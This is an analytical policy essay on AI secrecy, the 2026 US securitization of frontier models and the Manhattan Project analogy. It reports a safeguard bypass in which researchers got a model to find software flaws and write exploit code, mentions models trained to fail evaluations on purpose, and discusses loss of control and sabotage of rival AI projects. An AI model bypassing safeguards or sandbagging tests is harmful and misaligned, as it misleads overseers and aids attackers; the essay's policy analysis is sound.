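Restricting what each group knew caused a safety problem even inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have set off an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them how the material behaved. The army let Feynman explain the danger to them only after Los Alamos said it couldn't otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

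Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the scientists' reassurances. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations persuaded the team that it would not, and they were right. Ord objects that no outsider could review the work, even though everyone on Earth had an interest in the answer and the scientists badly wanted to go ahead. In 1954 American bomb designers made a serious error in a similar kind of calculation. They thought one form of lithium would add nothing to a test explosion, and the blast was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

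Some nuclear experts now draw this distinction within their own field. Korda, in *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, wants to keep instructions for building weapons secret. But he thinks governments needlessly hide the size and purpose of their arsenals, which leads others to assume the worst.

Software security has the best-developed method for handling evidence that can warn people of a danger but also help someone cause harm. Someone who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for fixing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Deadlines exist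 because companies used to leave reported flaws unfixed as long as nobody else knew about them. In 2022 Project Zero reported that the average time to a fix had fallen from about 80 days to 52 in three years, although other pressures may have contributed.

OpenAI recorded its breach of the Australian Medicare portal internally four weeks before it emailed the agency. During that time, only OpenAI knew about the security hole, which only the agency could fix. Under the software rule, OpenAI would have told the agency at once and the public after the repair.

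The method fits some AI problems better than others. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can fix the weakness for every user. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because people will keep using the old copies, so it may be wise to disclose that the weakness exists but withhold indefinitely how to exploit it. If the danger is a new ability, such as finding flaws in banking software, the banks have to make the repairs, so they need the warning as much as the developer does.

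There is a reasonable case for keeping some incident reports confidential. Companies may write down less if every near miss can end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, which is why aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes. But those reports still go to somebody outside the airline who can act on them. The aviation example therefore doesn't justify a developer withholding evidence of danger from everyone outside the company, and neither does the case for guarding model weights.

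### Safety rules that the public can't read

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The government classified the tests and thresholds, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was not classified.

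Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use detailed tests of hacking ability to evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on them, or to fail them on purpose. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies might stay away if officials couldn't promise to protect their trade secrets.

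None of these arguments explains why the general rules have to be secret. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a person familiar with the briefing said the framework didn't clearly define which models count as "state-of-the-art" or as a national-security risk. Small developers who weren't at the briefing can't tell whether the rules cover them, and they worry that customers will prefer models with government approval. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat every company alike. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants stronger AI rules, wrote that the rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

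The government hasn't said why it won't release its framework for evaluating AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or didn't want comments from outside experts. A column in Semafor suggests instead that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. If that is right, secrecy is a poor choice even for the government, because new, weak tests would benefit most from outside criticism.

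Nuclear regulators already have a better arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attack a power station must be able to withstand, including trained attackers, insiders and vehicle bombs, but withholds the number of attackers and the details of their weapons. Anyone can read the rule and argue that it is too weak, while someone planning a raid learns little. The White House could similarly publish which AI models need a review, who decides, how a company can appeal, and whether each model passed, and withhold only the test questions and the companies' technical secrets.

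On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month, six companies signed separate commitments on independent audits and internal controls. The White House announced these openly, so Duball was able to describe them in some detail in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

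## What changes when national security agencies take charge of AI?

The unpublished White House framework is part of a wider change in 2026, when the American government began to treat the most capable AI models as a matter of national security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how issues become security matters, a process they call securitization. Someone, usually a political leader, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the leader can set aside rules that would normally apply, for example by keeping decisions secret or acting without the usual debate.

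If the audience rejects the claim, the leader has only attempted securitization. For Buzan and colleagues, securitization can succeed even if the leader takes no exceptional measures, as long as enough people would now accept them. They generally see securitization as a failure of ordinary politics, though they allow that it is sometimes unavoidable. Later scholars have complained that the theory doesn't clearly define the audience. For AI, it could be Congress, the courts, the companies or the public.

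Saying that AI creates security risks is a more modest claim than saying that a government has securitized it. Explosives create security risks too, and governments control them with ordinary licences that anyone can read about. To show that a government has securitized AI, a critic needs evidence of each step.

| Step | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a threat | Leaders argue in public that the country's survival is at stake | A document with "national security" in its title |
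| Acceptance | Legislators, judges or voters agree that normal rules should give way | A company obeys an order |
| Exceptional measures | Officials bypass procedures that they would normally follow | Legislators pass a new law in the usual way |

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. They must adopt the newest models faster and from several suppliers. They must also make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. If a company repeatedly violates these policies, agencies must end its contracts, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

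These clauses followed a dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A few parts of the memorandum go beyond purchasing. It gives defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and a classified annex is to follow. It also directs several agencies to help willing companies protect their models, for example by sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff.

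Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees a real change. The Biden administration sent frontier models for testing to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the new approach brings testing into the security agencies. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. They may both be right, but taken alone, the memorandum is poor evidence of securitization, because armies normally test what they buy and the memorandum doesn't cover what companies may sell to the public. Civil-liberties groups had a different complaint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

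### Eighteen days of export controls

The evidence became much stronger a week later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either version in any country.

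The government had banned foreign users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company saw no other way to obey in time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence by writing privately to a single company, if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use of the powers was new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Since 2009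 it had publicly advised that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. The letter also applied the military-intelligence regulation to the whole world, although the regulation names particular countries.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how a court might have ruled against the government. American law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released anything. The government could reply that rivals can question a model millions of times and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. But the rules already exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. By the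 same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't count as a release either. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and a month later Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, still called the law unsettled.

The government's reason is less clear than its legal power. Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specifics. The trigger was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

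According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing group within Commerce (S&P Global, 2026).

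Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same code. If so, the ban kept nothing in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a better bypass would expose the model's full hacking ability, which Anthropic describes as greater than that of almost any human expert, but the public has seen no government analysis to support that worry.

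On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the original order of 12 June as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt reports of serious bypasses and computing power for research.

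### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Before this, the White House had settled on a gentler procedure, a voluntary review. President Trump planned to sign an order on it in May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that the review could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

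On 2 June 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials design a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the director of the NSA then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

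Lutnick's letter came ten days later, and other developers took notice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. The administration agreed to a wide release in July. Kessler told Congress that month that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's route.

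*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. Officials set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when everyone else gets it, all without a law from Congress. Officials finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer, such as whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

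"De facto licensing" describes the pressure on companies fairly well, but it makes the system sound more protective than it is. A licence holder knows the conditions and can usually contest a decision to withdraw the licence. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch but lost the model three days after it, so a company can cooperate and still have no assurance. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases both began before officials had finished the framework, and they offer little evidence of how officials have used it since.

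### How well the theory fits

There is good evidence that exceptional measures were used. The department took a product away from users worldwide by sending a private letter, which relied on a legal theory that the department's own advice contradicted. Kessler said such letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

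There is much less evidence that anyone accepted a claim about national survival. The executive order mentions "new national security considerations", but more of its opening is about the dangers of overregulation. Lutnick made the strongest claim in a letter that the public saw only because Bloomberg published it. Anthropic obeyed but objected. Six days after the ban, members of Congress sent Lutnick questions about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) calls a "significant new application" of export law. At Kessler's hearing, both Republicans and Democrats questioned the export bureau's priorities.

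Buzan and colleagues argue that when a kind of threat keeps returning, a society builds its acceptance of security measures into permanent institutions, so officials no longer have to persuade anyone each time they act. Export control is one such institution. Congress had long ago accepted that some technology mustn't reach hostile armies, so Lutnick only had to put Fable in that category. The American government had therefore partly securitized AI by using a power that earlier legislators had granted for other technologies.

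### What security agencies can offer

There are good reasons to involve these agencies, starting with their knowledge of threats. A company can test whether its model helps someone write malicious code, but it can't easily find out which foreign groups are trying to do so or what they still lack. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that this knowledge will stay highly classified and out of companies' reach unless government and industry build a routine way to share it. Hersman calls the events of June a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and wants a permanent centre to combine what each side knows about threats.

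The NSA also employs people with unusual skill at breaking into computers, because it spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. They can judge whether attack code would work on a real target. It isn't clear how much this skill mattered in June. Cybersecurity News (2026) mentions concerns from NSA reviewers, while Kessler credited the civilian testers at CAISI.

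The same skill gives the NSA a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. Hackers stole and published the tool that exploited it, and in 2017 attackers used the tool in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA may not always want the public to have a model that helps software owners find and repair such flaws. That is a reason to have the agency advise on AI models but give someone other than its director the final decision.

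Speed is another advantage, since nobody can undo an attack or recall a download. The June letter took effect within hours, but it relied on a Commerce power that bypassed the defence establishment, so its speed is not evidence for putting security agencies in charge. Congress could give any regulator a similar emergency power and add safeguards. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and suggests making the restriction temporary, requiring officials to disclose it, and letting courts review it and Congress overturn it.

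Security agencies can also pressure companies by awarding or withholding contracts. This pressure has limits, as Nguyen points out, because the government depends on models it didn't design and can't reproduce. It has no effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

### What they may overlook

The executive order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing viruses could escape review. Hersman expects biological misuse to become the next serious concern, citing a test in which 2025 models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. The test measured knowledge, however, and not the ability to make a weapon. Solutions designed for cyber attacks may work poorly against biological ones, because cyber attacks happen constantly and leave evidence to study, while biological attacks are rare and companies have no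 established way to discuss them with the government.

The NSA has no particular reason to notice harms that involve no enemy, such as a chatbot making some of its users mentally ill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The order doesn't stop health or consumer agencies from acting on such harms. But President Trump revoked the earlier order that had given several of them work on AI, and a government has a limited number of people who can test a frontier model.

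Public scrutiny also suffers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to single companies. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that officials did this, but outsiders would struggle to find out under secret rules. There is already some evidence of unequal treatment, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview of the framework. Stan also reports that groups on the left and right want the framework published. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing a regularly updated measure of compute or capability so that developers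 can tell whether the review applies to them.

Security agencies' involvement also affects relations with other countries. The June letter shut out allies as well as China. The memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and Chinese negotiators will consider that promise when judging any American offer to cooperate. If NSA staff work closely with American laboratories, Beijing has more reason to regard the laboratories as military sites and to suspect that inspectors are spies. Agreement could still be possible, since military officers carried out many of the inspections under nuclear treaties.

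*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Anthropic's new filter, for example, stops nearly all uses of one bypass but also gets in the way of more programmers doing honest work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the filter prevents, how much the programmers lose and whether attackers can use another model. Somebody also has to decide who should weigh those things. An official who calls the filter a cybersecurity measure may well end the discussion without answering any of these questions.

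### How much authority has moved

The claim that security agencies have taken charge of American AI is true of some decisions and false of others.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are "covered" | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Decisive |
| How to test hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency | Large |
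| Whether foreigners may use a model | Commerce Department | Small in June 2026 |
| Which models the armed forces use | Defence officials | Decisive, as before |

The Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, was the only agency to force a frontier model off the market in these events. The Treasury's prominence is odd too, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect it reflects Bessent's personal influence on AI policy.

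Congress has considered several agencies to regulate AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, and its supporters argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". By 4 December their view was prevailing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models.

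The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is full licensing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

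These proposals are good evidence that a permanent move to the security agencies isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about who holds power now, because none of them is law. A regulator in Commerce wouldn't necessarily be more open, since Commerce sent the June letter, so the procedure matters more than the department. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Rasser answers the objection that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that something close to capture has already happened, because one company's untested claim helped take another company's product off the market. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

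Britain has adopted the language of security but hasn't given its intelligence agencies control of AI. Its AI Security Institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, belongs to the science and technology ministry and can't stop a release. The European Union leaves national security to its member states, and the AI Act excludes military uses. But the Act lets the European Commission, a civilian body, make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Commission must follow published rules, and the developer can go to court. Governments can therefore give the power to remove a dangerous model to a civilian body instead of a security agency.

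### Did the nuclear comparison cause the shift?

Comparisons with nuclear weapons do not seem to have driven the change in American policy, because the administration was already using them when it was loosening the rules on AI. The energy secretary was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, weeks after the same administration had revoked federal safety requirements for AI.

The policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an earlier version of Mythos was too good at hacking to release publicly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper, and linked this to models that find security flaws extraordinarily quickly. The later documents fit that account. The executive order defines covered models by their hacking ability, the June ban followed a report about software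 flaws, and neither the order nor the memorandum mentions nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's approach with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors.

Nuclear history may still have influenced the response indirectly, by making it seem natural for a government to treat a powerful technology as a state secret. The memorandum also gives a role to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that the White House has likened to the Manhattan Project. But the influence of nuclear history is hard to separate from the general habits of security agencies, which use export controls and classified tests for many technologies besides nuclear weapons.

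Mythos's hacking ability gave officials a reason to act in 2026, but it doesn't explain everything they did, such as why they chose a secret letter to one company. Before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president urged him to require tests of advanced models, partly out of distrust of Silicon Valley. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over its military contract, and Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect that personal animosity played a part in the ban.

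## Is the Manhattan Project a sound model for AI development?

The Manhattan Project was a concentrated state effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. Advocates of a similar project for AI want the United States to reach superintelligence, or at least human-level AI, before China does.

### What the army bought

The US Army tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. By the end of that year the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. About 90 per cent of the money went on making enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. In its most expensive year the project took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output, which would be more than $120 billion today.

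The army knew what it was trying to build. A British report had already estimated in 1941 that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, so most of the remaining work was engineering on an enormous scale. General Groves paid for several methods at once when nobody knew which would work, including three ways of enriching uranium.

He also had powers that a peacetime official lacks. The project got priority for scarce materials, took land from thousands of people and hid its budget from nearly all of Congress. Private companies did much of the work, but the government was their only customer for it. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors, agreed to a profit of one dollar.

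The project began because scientists feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that this threat had largely subsided by the time the project gathered pace. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos the next month on grounds of conscience. Almost everyone else stayed, and work continued through the first test, two months after Germany surrendered.

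### What Washington has proposed and paid for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its 32 recommendations. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others and is a fair modern equivalent of the priority Groves had for materials.

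The recommendation does not specify a budget, director or laboratory, and its goal is much vaguer than building a bomb. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking, but also says that such AI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A model could meet the first standard but not the second, so officials could argue indefinitely about whether the programme had achieved its goal. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but Congress has not created the programme.

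Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to the laboratory at Oak Ridge. His department later called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post on X, which Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes. Neither statement provided any funding.

President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the work it describes is more ordinary. The Energy Department is to build a platform where researchers can use federal data and supercomputers to train scientific models, and AI agents can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order also asks for at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from fusion to biotechnology. The mission has money, but the order makes much of the work depend on how much Congress provides.

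A year later, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions. In October the department announced another $159 million in awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools, and other federal agencies have joined the mission.

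But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis, less than half of one per cent of the $120 billion above. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, calls it a "decade-long endeavor". He has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

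| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Artificial general intelligence | Twice the scientific productivity within a decade |
| Who does the work | Laboratories and contractors under the army | Existing companies | Hundreds of institutions, with company partners |
| Public money | About $35 billion in today's money | No sum named | About $468 million for 2027 in the Senate's draft |
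| Crash program? | Yes | Yes in intention, but never funded | No |

Genesis is a large research programme that uses AI, but it isn't trying to build superintelligence. It is likened to the Manhattan Project mainly as a compliment. The spending that resembles a crash programme comes from private companies, which put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centres. But these companies compete with one another for customers, and nobody can tell them all what to make, as General Leslie Groves could when he directed the Manhattan Project.

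### Gibbons's objections

Gibbons argues that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command and control, Gibbons finds the comparison of company heads with a president useful as a warning. Some members of Congress want to stop a president from ordering a nuclear first strike alone, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision. A similar rule for AI would require a second approval before anyone released a dangerous model. A state project wouldn't automatically include such a rule, and it could move the decision from several company heads to one official.

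The bomb and AI differ most in the safety problems they pose. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point observes that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A rushed project has less time to guard against that risk.

The project framing also implies a moment of victory. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. The Modern War Institute essay adds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them. A country that built the best model first could therefore fall behind a country that made better use of a slightly worse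 one. Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, but a crash program would reduce both.

### Why a race could defeat itself

Advocates of a race can answer that superintelligence is the exception, because it would arrive suddenly and decide everything. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing a mistake. They identify two assumptions behind the race:

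1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States put their own survival first, act rationally and understand what superintelligence would mean.

If both are true, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers in turn. The first is war. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. America could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but so much construction and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Chinese spying makes this worse for the leader, because China keeps up if the spying works and has more reason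 to attack if it fails.

The next danger is losing control of the system, which would be catastrophic if the system could defeat the world's armies. An advantage that large would require AI to improve extremely fast, so engineers would have little time to develop new methods of control, and competition would push them to skip steps.

If America got past both dangers, the few people in charge of the system would hold the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, even though the project is meant to defend democracy.

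Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

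Let *p* be America's estimate of the probability that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to America, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

That result depends heavily on the scores. The race's advocates think being left behind would be a disaster, which is consistent with the argument's own assumptions. In the table below, each country still scores 10 if both hold back, and the other scores vary.

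| Racing alone | Both race | Left behind | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | −100 | 93% |
| 2 | −50 | −100 | 86% |
| −40 | −50 | −100 | 50% |

A state that fears being left behind needs very good inspections before it will agree not to race, unless it believes that racing would be terrible even without a competitor. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the difficulty with an example in which America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. America will then build it, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

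Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Mutual restraint can therefore be rational, but it depends more on inspections than the paper suggests.

### How likely are the assumptions?

The decisive advantage is the most doubtful of them. It requires AI to make a sudden leap and then to find or disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. AI could help submarines hide as well as help an enemy find them. If Fearon is right, war is less likely, but the winner of the race would also gain less. Katzke and Futerman's argument is conditional, and they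 don't object to a country that merely wants a general lead in technology.

The assumption that governments are well informed is also questionable. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see little public sign that China is racing towards it, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in a race for survival. Katzke and Futerman reason that America has no motive to race if China is unaware of the stakes. But believing that China is racing would be motive enough, just as the Manhattan Project ran for three years against a German bomb programme that was never close to success.

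War between China and the United States over AI looks possible but not likely. Both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over research that appears harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and say it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

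Advocates of racing have a serious reply to the worry about losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use a healthy lead to pause and make the system controllable before anyone caught up. This works only if the government is willing to use its lead that way and the lead is long. Ord's work on wartime spying makes a long lead doubtful. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to stand by until America has won, and then to accept an American safety regime or be forced to.

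The worry about concentrated power is sound, but it applies at least as much to a company that builds superintelligence as to a government. That is a reason to limit the power of whoever builds it first, but it isn't enough to decide whether the state should run the project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some opponents of a Manhattan Project for AI have borrowed from a later period of nuclear history. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected a state project to reach superintelligence first. They argued that rivals would notice such a project and sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

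They turned this objection into a strategy. As Hatz explains, they adapted Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, holds that a country won't try to gain dominance through superintelligence if its rivals can sabotage the attempt. A rival might begin by spying, move on to secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Their strategy would also strengthen American competitiveness and, as a form of nonproliferation, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors.

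The comparison leaves out an important difference in what provokes a strike. Under nuclear deterrence, a country avoids retaliation by not attacking, and everyone knows what an attack is. Under the AI version, it must avoid research that its rival considers too advanced, and the rival must strike first to carry out its threat. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nothing comparable is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, or the moment when an AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A government that waits for certainty will therefore probably act too late, but striking too early would start a war for nothing.

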